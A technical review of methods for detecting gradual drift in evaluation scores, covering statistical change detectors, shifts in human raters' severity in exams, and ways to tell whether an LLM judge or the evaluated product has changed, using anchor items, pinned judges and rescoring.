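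*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* tested ten detectors on 16 streams, and the streams with gradual changes were mostly among the hardest. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that results also vary with the classifier whose errors the detector monitors. On one gradual stream, ADWIN missed 20% to 40% of the changes across three classifiers, with average delays of 405 to 603 observations. DDM, from which RDDM was developed, ranged from one false alarm in about 238,000 observations to one in 1,400. Its delay was shortest, at 358 observations, with the classifier for which it missed 80% of the changes. The delay figures include only detected changes, so a detector that finds only the easy ones can look fast.

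*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared eight detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. The table shows the four that raised false alarms in fewer than 10% of streams. PITMonitor is Farran's own method, an e-process that tests whether the reliability of a model's predicted probabilities has changed.

| Detector | False alarms | Sudden: detected, mean delay | Mixture: detected, mean delay | Three stages: detected, mean delay |
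|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM-A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |

In the mixed condition, half of all cases came from the new regime for the first 500 observations after the change began, so the average jumped halfway at once and the rest of the way later. ADWIN's identical delays for sudden and mixed changes therefore don't show that it handles slow change well. The three-stage condition, in which the change spread to more kinds of input at each stage, is closer to a slow decline. There ADWIN took four times as long as for a sudden change, and PITMonitor took 25 times as long.

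Farran and *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* both ran the competing detectors at their default settings, which can make comparisons misleading. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested sudden changes first at the default settings and then with each detector tuned to raise no false alarms on healthy streams. Page-Hinkley missed 5% of changes at its default settings, but after tuning it missed every change in one of the benchmark's stream families. DDM raised false alarms on healthy streams at every setting tried. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison, at matched false-alarm rates, for slow declines in a model judge's scores.

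### Where the delay starts

All these delays count from a recorded start, which is partly arbitrary for a gradual change. During the slide in the running example, the evidence grows with the cube of time, so the first 50 observations supply only an eighth of the evidence available by the 100th. Even a perfect detector would have very little evidence during those first 50 observations, but they would still count toward its delay.

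The detection delay for a gradual change depends heavily on the point from which it is measured. With normally distributed noise, Gan's CUSUM needs about 84 observations on average to detect a sudden drop of 0.10. For the slide that stops after 100 observations, it needs roughly 135 from the start. The delay is about 85 if measured from the middle of the slide, about the same as for the sudden drop, but only 35 if measured from the end, which would make the gradual change seem much easier to detect.

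The recorded date of a change can also cause a correct alarm to be scored as false. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* counts alarms as detections only within a fixed number of observations after the recorded start. If a slow change first becomes noticeable after that period, the benchmark records both a miss and a false alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues avoid this by extending the period beyond the end of the change, but they still measure the delay from its start. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) found that a competing method tended to report one gradual change twice, at its start and at its end, and the scoring counted one report as false.

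Estimates of the date have the same problem. PITMonitor's estimates of when a change happened, made after an alarm, were off by an average of 1.2 observations for sudden changes and about 1,840 for changes in three stages. In another test by Farran, with stages of increasing strength, the estimates were off by an average of about 1,808 observations from the first stage but only 266 from the strongest. A team that searches its release notes around the estimated date would find the step that did the most damage but might miss the one that began the decline.

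The size of the fall when the alarm sounds doesn't depend on the recorded date. At a slope of 0.001 standard deviations per observation, Gan's CUSUM alarms after an average of 187 observations, when the level has fallen by 0.19 standard deviations, or 0.075 in the running example's pass rate. At a slope of 0.01 it alarms after 52 observations, but by then the level has fallen by 0.52 standard deviations, or about 0.21 in the pass rate.

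## Human raters whose standards move

Once a monitor has raised an alarm about a slow decline, the team still has to find out whether the answers got worse or the raters got stricter. Exam boards face the same problem when raters spend days or weeks marking essays. In the simplest model,

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} - \text{severity} + \text{noise}$$

so adding one point to an answer's quality and one point to the rater's severity leaves the score unchanged. One score per answer can't separate the two.

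### Separating the rater from the answer

Suppose rater A's essays average 3.9 out of 5 and rater B's average 3.4. If they read different essays, B may be stricter or may have read weaker essays. If they read the same essays, essay quality can't explain the gap, so B is about half a point stricter. Partial overlap is also enough, because if A shares some essays with B, and B shares others with C, the exam board can compare A with C through B.

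The many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre introduced in 1989, makes all these comparisons at once. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, writes it as a formula for the probability of each score. An equivalent form gives the odds of a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = 1.7\,(\theta_j - \beta_i - \beta_r - d_k)$$

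Here $\theta_j$ is the ability of examinee $j$, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$, $\beta_r$ is the severity of rater $r$ and $d_k$ is the threshold between the scores $k-1$ and $k$. The factor 1.7 only sets the scale. Ability has a standard deviation of 1 across examinees, and the other terms use the same unit.

Pass/fail scores have only one threshold. If an answer passes with probability 0.80, a rise of 0.32 in the rater's severity lowers that to 0.70, the drop in the running example. The same rise lowers a borderline answer from 0.50 to 0.37, but a very good one only from 0.98 to 0.97. How much a stricter rater lowers the average score therefore depends on how many answers are near the borderline.

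The basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and use the score categories in the same way. Uto relaxes the second assumption by giving each rater separate thresholds, which can show, for example, that a rater avoids the highest and lowest scores.

### Severity by the day

One can let severity change by replacing $\beta_r$ with $\beta_{rt}$, the severity of rater $r$ in period $t$, and estimating each period separately. This is a rolling window that moves forward a whole period at a time. Short periods give noisy estimates because they contain fewer scores. In one of Uto's simulations, with 500 examinees and five raters, dividing the scores into five periods instead of three raised the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.11 to 0.29.

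Uto's alternative is a Markov model, in which each period's severity depends on the one before. The first period's severity comes from a standard normal distribution, and after that

$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\ \sigma_r)$$

This is the random walk from the discussion of window length, with a separate step size $\sigma_r$ for each rater. Suppose one day's scores alone give an estimate of a rater's severity with a standard error of 0.25. After many days, the Kalman filter gives the newest day a weight of 0.33 for a steady rater with $\sigma_r = 0.10$, which is like averaging about five days. For an erratic rater with $\sigma_r = 0.70$, the weight is 0.90, so earlier days have little effect on the estimate.

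The model estimates $\sigma_r$ from the data, so each rater effectively gets a different window length. It also fits all periods together, so the estimate for day 2 draws on days 3 and 4. Fitting all periods together suits an exam board that adjusts marks after scoring ends, but not a live monitor.

The analyst still has to choose a setting, because four or five periods give little information about a rater's step size. Uto gives $\sigma_r$ a prior distribution with median $e^{\mu}$ and sets $\mu$ by hand. When each essay had only two or three raters, setting $\mu$ to −5 flattened real changes in severity, while setting it to 0 made steady raters look unstable. Uto recommends −2, which gives a median step of 0.14 and also fitted the real data best.

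### What the Markov model gained

The simulations covered 100 to 500 examinees, 5 or 10 raters and 3 or 5 periods. Most raters were steady, but 40% had much larger steps. The table gives typical errors, averaged over the settings.

| Raters per examinee | Severity, separate periods | Severity, Markov | Ability, separate periods | Ability, Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244 | 0.165 | 0.329 | 0.322 |
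| 3 | 0.336 | 0.247 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.552 |

The Markov model cut the error in severity by about 30%, which matters to someone supervising raters, but it improved the estimates of examinees' ability by only 2 to 3%. Uto generated the data from the Markov model itself, so the conditions favoured that model.

Uto also ran a test on real data, in which ten raters each scored 134 student essays over four days. Each rater scored about a quarter of the essays per day, in a different random order. This design can reveal a shift that all the raters share, because different raters read the same essay on different days. If everyone had scored the same essays on the same day, a general rise in severity would have looked like a day of weak essays. A product's score stream usually has this problem, because raters score each day's answers as they arrive.

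Five additional raters followed instructions to misbehave. One became stricter every day, and the model's estimates of that rater's severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32, enough to lower an 80% chance of a pass to 23%. The model also recovered the patterns of a rater who became more lenient and one who alternated. Among the ten ordinary raters, eight had severity estimates that stayed within a range of 0.20 over the four days, and the other two moved by 0.46 and 0.58. The eight look steady partly because the model pulls estimates for neighbouring days together.

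### The same performances, early and late

The clearest evidence that examiners themselves change comes from a medical school. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a practical exam at Keele University in which 113 students moved between stations and an examiner at each station scored them from 6 to 27. Between live students, some examiners also scored filmed performances. The same film came early in the session for one examiner and late for another.

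Videos in the first eight positions received an average of 19.9 points, and later ones received 18.6. The 1.3-point difference is 6.2% of the scale's range and 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), a small effect by the usual convention. Still, 24% of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for a change of that size to alter the result.

The exam's scores as a whole showed no significant trend. They fell by 0.06 points per position ($p = 0.09$), or about 0.5 points between the middle of the early half and the middle of the late half. The decline is in the same direction as the video result, so I read it as a weak measurement, not as evidence that examiners were steady.

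Only the videos could show whether the examiners' standards had changed, because the quality of the recorded performances was fixed. A low score for a live student late in the day could come from a tired student, a weaker student or a stricter examiner. The analysis of the whole exam adjusted for each student's general level, but no adjustment can show how well a particular student did at a particular station. Earlier studies had only live scores, so they couldn't tell whether the students or the examiners had changed, and their results conflict. Yeates and colleagues cite one exam in which scores rose by 0.88% per station and another in which they fell by 0.14%.

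The result is limited because the examiners knew which performances were videos, participation was voluntary, and the data came from a single exam that the researchers had run for another purpose. It also provides little evidence about individual examiners, since the single-look formula requires about 50 scores to detect a shift of 0.35 standard deviations reliably, and no examiner saw more than 17 performances in a session. The study found the shift by pooling 157 video scores from 38 examiners, so examiners who became more lenient could have offset part of it.

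### The influence of the previous case

A score can also depend on what the rater has just seen. In a contrast effect, a strong performance makes the next one look worse. Yeates and colleagues found no sign of this, although earlier experiments had found moderate effects. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports the opposite, assimilation, in which a score moves towards the previous one. Assimilation therefore adds to the correlation between neighbouring scores.

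*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds such an effect to the facet model. A coefficient for each rater measures how much the quality of the previous case raises or lowers the rater's severity on the current one. The model also lets discrimination, the ability to tell good work from bad, change smoothly over the session. A tired rater may give nearly everyone a middling score, which makes the scores less informative but can leave their average unchanged, and a rolling mean would then miss the shift.

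### Essay scoring over days and years

Studies of essay raters over short periods have produced mixed results. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated severity in five successive periods and found that raters drifted towards the mean. Noise can produce some of this pattern, since a rater who looks extreme partly by chance will usually look less extreme next time. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, review several studies that lasted three to seven days. One found no drift, and another found differences of 0.14 score points between days, about 24% of a standard deviation, which is close to the drop in the running example.

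Zupanc and Štrumbelj's data cover five years of a Slovenian school-leaving exam, with 38,910 essays and 221 raters. Individual raters' severity partly persisted from year to year (correlations of 0.37 to 0.55), and the size of their biases showed no discernible trend as they gained experience. However, the model forces the raters' biases to add up to zero, so if all of them had become stricter in the same year, it would have attributed the lower scores to weaker essays.

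They also found that severity was a smaller problem than inconsistency. With two raters per essay, half of the final scores were at least 2 points away from the essay's estimated true quality, on a 50-point scale. Correcting for each rater's severity reduced that distance to 1.5 points. The remaining error came from inconsistency, which correcting for severity cannot remove.

Drift can be small in a large testing programme. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports a cumulative effect on students' results of less than one point on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. The company scores such tests commercially, so it has an interest in that finding.

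### Seeding prescored papers

Exam boards can create repeated items by mixing prescored papers into a rater's pile. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) used benchmark essays to check readers of a US exam for changes in severity, accuracy and use of the scale. Zupanc and Štrumbelj list the study among those that found changes in severity.

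A related method, trend scoring, compares two exam dates by having raters on the second date rescore a set of responses from the first (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). The set may contain equal numbers from every score category, which gives more information about rare scores, or follow the original distribution, which gives a better idea of how far the overall average has moved.

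A prescored paper can help detect a shift in a rater's standards even if its reference score is imperfect. If the reference is half a point too high at every check, the error cancels when one compares the rater's early and late results. Teams use anchor items in the same way to check model judges.

The main limit is the number of seeded essays each rater scores. Raters in the Slovenian exam typically scored about 100 essays a year. If one in 20 were seeded, each rater would score five, which is enough to detect a large change but far too few to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. The exam board would have to pool results across raters or seed more essays, and seeded essays take time that raters could spend on new ones.

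The choice of statistic matters too, because correlation ignores any constant shift. A clinician who rated every case one level more severely than the reference would still have a correlation of 1. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012) asked clinicians to rate ten prescored case descriptions after training, then ten more one year and three years later. Among 315 clinicians with external trainers, the average correlation with the reference ratings for children's behaviour towards others fell from 0.953 to 0.885 after one year and was 0.945 after three, by which time 122 of them had dropped out. These figures can't show whether the group became stricter.

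### Evaluators who revise their criteria

People who judge AI output may also change what they are looking for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. Developers in the study kept revising their criteria, helped by reading the outputs. The paper compares them with teachers who adjust a rubric when they notice common errors, and suggests asking people to regrade earlier outputs after each revision.

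A single severity term can't describe a change in which qualities an evaluator rewards. If an evaluator starts to care about formatting, well-formatted answers may gain as much as badly formatted ones lose, so the average score stays the same.

Shankar and colleagues also point out that replacing the underlying model can cause criteria to drift, because people develop their criteria in response to particular outputs. This makes even an announced product change hard to evaluate, since the evaluators' criteria may change along with the product. Asking evaluators to rescore some old outputs after the release would separate the two effects.

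Later work raises doubts about how much of this is real drift. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts wrote criteria before seeing any outputs and revised them afterwards, often adding points about formatting and readability. The paper raises the question of whether the experts had learned something general about the task or were reacting to the examples they had seen. One could test this by giving them fresh outputs and seeing whether they still apply the new criteria. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) also records users changing their criteria step by step, in some cases to make them more general.

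Methods from educational testing are also reaching AI evaluation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) cites work by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish from the same year that corrects human labels using item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model.

### Discounting older preferences

Developers often train language models on preference labels, in which a rater picks the better of two answers. A change in the rater's criteria affects these labels, but a pure change in severity doesn't, because a rater who becomes stricter with both answers by the same amount will still pick the same one.

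*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method, to changing preferences. The adapted method multiplies the training loss for each label by $\gamma^{a}$, where $a$ is the label's age in time steps and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This is exponential weighting with $\alpha = 1-\gamma$. Several of the paper's experiments use $\gamma = 0.95$, equivalent to a window of 39 steps.

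In one experiment, the labels covered 100 steps and the preferences changed at step 81. Only 20% of the labels reflected the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learned the old ones. Discounting older labels with $\gamma = 0.95$ gave the new labels about 65% of the total weight. Discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20% when nearly all preferences had reversed shortly before the end, and it did no measurable harm when preferences had not changed. In a simpler simulation, a sliding window eventually did about as well as discounting but needed more training steps.

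For one group of datasets, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which works only for announced changes. Discounting also assumes that newer labels are better. If annotators have drifted away from their instructions, discounting gives the most weight to the labels that follow the instructions least.

All the drift in these experiments was simulated. Son and colleagues switched between two automatic scoring models, or blended survey answers from one country into those from another, and assigned the dates themselves. The work on criteria observed real people, but they were still deciding what to look for, whereas annotators on a long project usually follow someone else's instructions. None of this work shows how far annotators' standards move over weeks of real labelling. The measured shifts, roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, come from exams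 and may not apply to annotators with different training and supervision. To measure drift in a real annotation stream, a team would need to record who gave each label and when, and have the annotators judge some items again later.

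## Telling a changed model judge from a changed system

Lower scores for the same filmed performances showed that examiners had become stricter, since the films had not changed. Teams can test a model judge in the same way, by having it rescore a fixed set of saved outputs over time.

### Two explanations for the same stream

Suppose 80% of a product's answers are good, and its judge passes 95% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. The pass rate is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80. It falls to 0.70 if the share of good answers drops to 67%, or if the answers stay the same and the judge starts passing only 82.5% of the good ones.

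If the results are independent, any given sequence of passes and failures is equally probable whether the judge or the system changed. A rolling mean, a CUSUM or an e-process is calculated from that sequence alone, so it behaves the same way in both cases, whatever its window length. More live scores would measure the 0.70 pass rate more precisely but wouldn't show which change produced it. Graded scores contain more detail, but using it requires assumptions about how systems and judges usually change.

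Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity. They add a third possible cause, the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's text. In one of their experiments, two judges debated which of two answers was better, and the code counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. They hadn't logged how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the change in accuracy came from the debate.

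### Anchor items and a guard period

Li adds a second source of evidence. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a fixed collection of saved answers with human labels. At regular positions in the live stream, the monitor draws one of these anchor items at random and has the current judge score it again. If $y$ is the judge's new score and $h$ the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor records

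$$g = \frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

which is 0.5 when the two agree. The baseline is the average of $g$ over the whole anchor set under the original judge. For each scoring criterion, one e-process bets that $g$ has fallen below the baseline and another that it has risen above it. With five criteria there are ten bets, and alarming when any of them reaches a wealth of 100 keeps the total false-alarm rate at 10% or less.

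Only the judge can move the average gap. The product doesn't regenerate the anchor answers, so a worse product or harder questions from customers affect the live scores but not the anchor scores. The probability of blaming an unchanged judge therefore stays below 10%, however badly the product fails.

As with prescored essays, constant errors in the human labels cancel out when the monitor compares the gap with its baseline. The labels can make the gap less noisy, because a good answer tends to get a high score from both the judge and the human. They also show whether the new judge is closer to human opinion than the old one.

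The main monitor looks for a fall in the live scores. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random sample. The monitor will also eventually alarm if the strong judge becomes stricter, so an alarm alone doesn't show whether the judge or the system changed. To distinguish the two, Li uses a guard period of $G$ items. The verdict is "judge" if the anchors alarm before the main monitor or within $G$ items after it. It is "system" if the anchors have still not alarmed $G$ items after the main monitor does.

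Attribution is therefore a race between two delays. If $T_{\text{main}}$ and $T_{\text{anchor}}$ are the positions of the two alarms, a changed judge leads to a wrong "system" verdict exactly when

$$T_{\text{main}} + G < T_{\text{anchor}}$$

Rescoring anchors more often or using a longer guard period makes this less likely. Collecting more strong-judge scores on live answers makes it more likely, because the main monitor then reacts faster to the misleading fall.

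### What the simulations found

Li tested the rule in the same simulations that compared the three detectors. Each stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and each condition had 60 streams on both HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. The strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some runs the product also became worse, but only on one topic and one criterion, with answers that the cheap judge overrated.

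In the subtlest test, the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the strong judge and raised the average score on each criterion by at most 0.07. The table shows how many streams had the change detected by the anchors, and the median delay in items.

| Anchor items | Rescored at | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th item | 4 of 60, 660 | 4 of 60, 810 |
| 150 | every 8th item | 37 of 60, 652 | 23 of 60, 516 |
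| 200 | every 5th item | 60 of 60, 498 | 50 of 60, 555 |

(The comparison with other detectors gave 97% rather than 60 of 60, probably because it left out two alarms from before the change.)

The sparsest schedule provides only 45 anchor scores in the 900 items after the change, compared with 180 for the densest. Li varied the number of anchors and the rescoring rate together, but the rate probably explains most of the difference, because the monitor draws anchors with replacement and a larger set doesn't produce more scores per day. A larger set mainly makes the anchors more representative.

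The stricter prompt is a harder test of attribution because it lowers the live scores. The next table shows how often the verdict was "system" even though the judge had changed. These runs used 200 anchors, with one rescored at every fifth item.

| Guard period | HelpSteer2, judge only | HelpSteer2, judge and system | TL;DR, judge only | TL;DR, judge and system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 10 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
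| 150 items | 8 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 300 items | 3 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

On HelpSteer2, lengthening the guard period from 50 to 300 items cut the errors from 29 to 10 out of 120. Most of the remaining errors are in runs where the system really had become worse, so the verdict was half right. On TL;DR the strict prompt lowered scores further, by up to 0.23 instead of 0.15, and the anchors alarmed after a median of 205 items instead of 370. (Li's abstract reports 240 correct verdicts out of 240 on TL;DR, but the results table covers 120 runs.)

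With too few anchors, the verdict can be "system" when only the judge has changed. This happened in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs with an artificial shift of 0.25, a guard period of 50, and 50 anchors rescored at every 20th item. The anchors took more than 400 items to raise an alarm, about 300 more than the main monitor. With 200 anchors rescored at every fifth item, they took 120 to 140 items, and the number of wrong verdicts fell to 0 for HelpSteer2 and 5 for TL;DR. A team with sparse anchors would be better off using an alarm that doesn't identify a cause.

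### Delay and cost

The guard period costs no money, but it delays the diagnosis. On HelpSteer2, the main monitor took a median of 585 items to detect a real fault in the product, and missed it in more than a quarter of runs. With a guard period of 300 items, the team typically couldn't blame the system until almost 900 items after the fault. The simulated streams ended 900 items after the change, so close to half of these guard periods would have run past the end.

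If scoring every live answer with the strong judge costs 1 unit, Li's main configuration costs about 0.64. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125, strong scores on 30% of live answers for 0.30, and the anchors for 0.20. The cheapest configuration costs 0.21, but it missed 95% of the product faults and used the sparse anchors that caught 4 of 60 judge changes. Scoring every live answer with the strong judge missed 2% of the faults and took a median of 327 items to detect one, so much of the saving comes from accepting slower and less reliable detection. These figures exclude the cost of paying people to label the anchors.

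### Where the verdict is weaker than it looks

No run with the lenient judge ended in a "system" verdict when only the judge had changed, but this is weak evidence for the method. The main monitor detects only falls in scores, and a lenient judge raises them, so it could hardly have triggered a false quality alarm. Li acknowledges this and relies on the strict prompt for the real test. A lenient judge that raises scores by 0.06 can also hide a 0.06 fall in quality. The anchors would show that the judge had changed, but not that quality had fallen.

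When both monitors alarm, the rule gives the verdict "judge", which also hides a simultaneous fault. With the strict prompt and the long guard period, this happened in 53 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which both the judge and the system had changed. Li reasons that the team can't trust the main monitor until it has recalibrated the judge. That is sensible as long as the team treats "judge" as a reason to check the product again, not as an all-clear.

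Pooling the anchors across topics dilutes a change confined to one topic. If a judge becomes stricter by 0.25 on coding questions alone, and these make up a sixth of the anchors, the average gap moves by only 0.04. That is smaller than several of the shifts from the lenient judge, which took about 500 items to detect. Separate anchors for each topic would avoid the dilution but require more rescoring.

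Li also warns that human standards can change after people have labelled the anchors. This can't trigger the alarm by itself, because an unchanged judge still gives the same average gap on frozen items with frozen labels. But if the team rewrites the judge's prompt to follow a new standard, the anchors will flag a change the team wanted. And if people become more demanding while the judge stays the same, the anchors won't reveal that the judge now passes answers people would reject.

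Human judges' standards may shift quickly. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month, which the paper attributes to rising standards. For each model, subtracting the monthly trend in pairs that didn't include it reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Frozen outputs therefore help here too, but only if people judge them again in each period, because labels collected once would have missed the trend.

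Li's simulations replay saved scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score, but real judges are less consistent. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a pinned version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. A baseline from a single pass over 200 anchors therefore contains some error, and an e-process will eventually flag that error as a change. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce this error.

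### Changes that an average misses

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a new judge can change scores. The origin of the scale can move, which shifts all scores together. The order of the scores can change because the new judge weights the criteria differently. The judge can also lose resolution and give nearly everything the same score.

They tested three version updates on research proposals derived from conference submissions, with 48 anchors and a larger pool of other proposals. Mean shifts are in standard deviations.

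| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the other proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each one, so someone reading a few of its comments might not have noticed the repetition. Monitoring the average score would have detected a change, but the team would probably have concluded that the judge had become generous.

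The comparison of the two Gemma versions shows why the anchors need to resemble the live answers. The new version was stricter than the old one by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. If a team's anchors were mostly weak and its live answers mostly strong, the anchor scores would fall while the live scores rose. The verdict "judge" would be correct, but adjusting the live scores to match the anchors would shift them in the wrong direction. Anchors can also understate a change. In a later test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the newer judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger pool.

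Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge goes live. If more than half the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates sound from flawed items, the team shouldn't deploy the new version. If the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each does with a rerun of the same version, the team should rescore its items or keep the old judge. If only the origin of the score scale has moved and more than 10% of items cross the decision boundary, recalibrating the scores may be enough. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the two later tests on commercial models are the only independent evidence for them. In both tests, recalibration was the audit's recommended action.

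Other studies also found that the effects of updates have no predictable direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* pre-registered the prediction that an update would change a judge's severity but not its agreement with human scores. Severity changed in all five updates tested, but agreement also clearly changed in four of them. The direction and size of these changes varied even within one provider's models. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax and found no significant change in accuracy. The releases' scores still may not be interchangeable, because equally accurate judges can make different mistakes.

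Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Zhu, in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, applied three versions of a judge prompt to the same saved outputs. The average total was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The first version rejected the format of all eight outputs, while the later ones accepted it. This is a tiny sample and an extreme case, but a rolling mean that included scores from two of these prompts would be meaningless. Yorke tested eight combinations of instructions and found a smaller effect. One combination, which had the judge give its verdict without reasoning and left out several other instructions, lowered the overall score by 4.09 points.

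### Pinning the judge or rescoring old answers

Zhu advises teams to pin the judge version and never pool scores across judge prompts. Pinning keeps the judge as constant as possible, so a fall in scores is more likely to come from the system. It works best with downloaded model weights. The judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* were accessed through names that the hosting company could reassign to a different model, and even a fixed model can behave differently if the company changes the software that runs it. Anchors are therefore still useful for checking that a pinned judge hasn't changed.

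A pinned judge can also become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges trained on the responses of existing models and found that most struggled to evaluate responses from newer ones. If the product improves beyond what the judge can assess, the judge's scores may become less accurate even while they remain comparable from month to month.

If a team keeps its old answers, it can have the new judge rescore them, which puts scores from before and after the switch on the same scale. For a rolling mean over 70 answers, this takes only 70 extra calls. If the average of the old answers falls from 0.80 to 0.70 under the new judge, the change of judge accounts for a drop of that size on the dashboard. If the old answers still average 0.80, the drop probably comes from a change in the system or in the questions it receives.

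Rescoring is also statistically efficient because both judges score the same answers. Suppose that, of 200 old answers, 15% pass under the old judge but fail under the new one, and 5% do the reverse. The pass rate drops by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.031. Comparing 200 old answers under one judge with 200 different answers under the other would give a standard error of 0.043, and any difference in quality between the two sets would distort the result.

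Recalibration takes less work than rescoring but corrects less of the difference between judges. After the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two judges put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Zhang and Yang reduced this to 19% by converting the scores with a formula fitted on the anchors. Such a formula can correct an average, but it cannot separate two proposals that had the same old score and now have different ones.

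### Fresh labels for new kinds of cases

Neither pinning the judge nor rescoring old answers can show how well the judge handles new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the cases have changed. Frozen anchors can't detect this drift because they contain only old cases, so the team needs people to label some recent answers.

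*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system that does this weekly with about 300 explanations, chosen to over-represent new catalogue items. At least three people rate them, and the judge passes if its results fall within the range of human disagreement. The judge stayed within that range in every week of a large online experiment. The range widens when people find a sample difficult, which is fair to the judge but makes the check less sensitive in those cases.

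When a person and a model judge disagree, either could be wrong. In the system described in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a person and the judge label each sampled conversation independently, and a second reviewer settles any disagreement. If agreement falls too far, the team investigates both the raters and the judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses fresh labels to test whether a judge's calibrated scores still have the right mean. It warns that a judge can pass this test while scoring one subgroup too high and another too low, because these errors can cancel out in the mean.

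### Combining cheap scores with trusted labels

Fresh labels are expensive, so several monitors combine a few of them with many cheap scores. This is known as prediction-powered inference. Suppose $N$ answers have only a cheap score $c_j$, and another $n$ have both a cheap score $c_i$ and a trusted label $y_i$. The estimated level is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \eta\,c_i\right)$$

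where $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the cheap judge. The first term is the cheap judge's average, and the second corrects it using the labelled answers. If people label a random sample, any bias in the cheap judge cancels out. It still cancels after the cheap judge changes, provided the same version scores both groups. A change in the cheap judge can therefore make this estimate noisier but can't shift it, so the attribution problem disappears as long as the labels themselves are sound. Li's main monitor lacks this protection because its trusted labels come from another model judge.

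How much the cheap scores help depends on their correlation $r$ with the labels. With the best choice of $\eta$, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

In the running example, adding 300 cheap scores that have a correlation of 0.7 with the trusted labels lowers the standard error from 0.089 to 0.066. This gives 20 labels the precision of 37, and even unlimited cheap scores would raise that only to 39. Li's cheap judge had a correlation of 0.81 with the strong judge on helpfulness but only 0.23 on verbosity. At those correlations, cheap scores can give 20 trusted scores the precision of at most 58 on helpfulness and 21 on verbosity.

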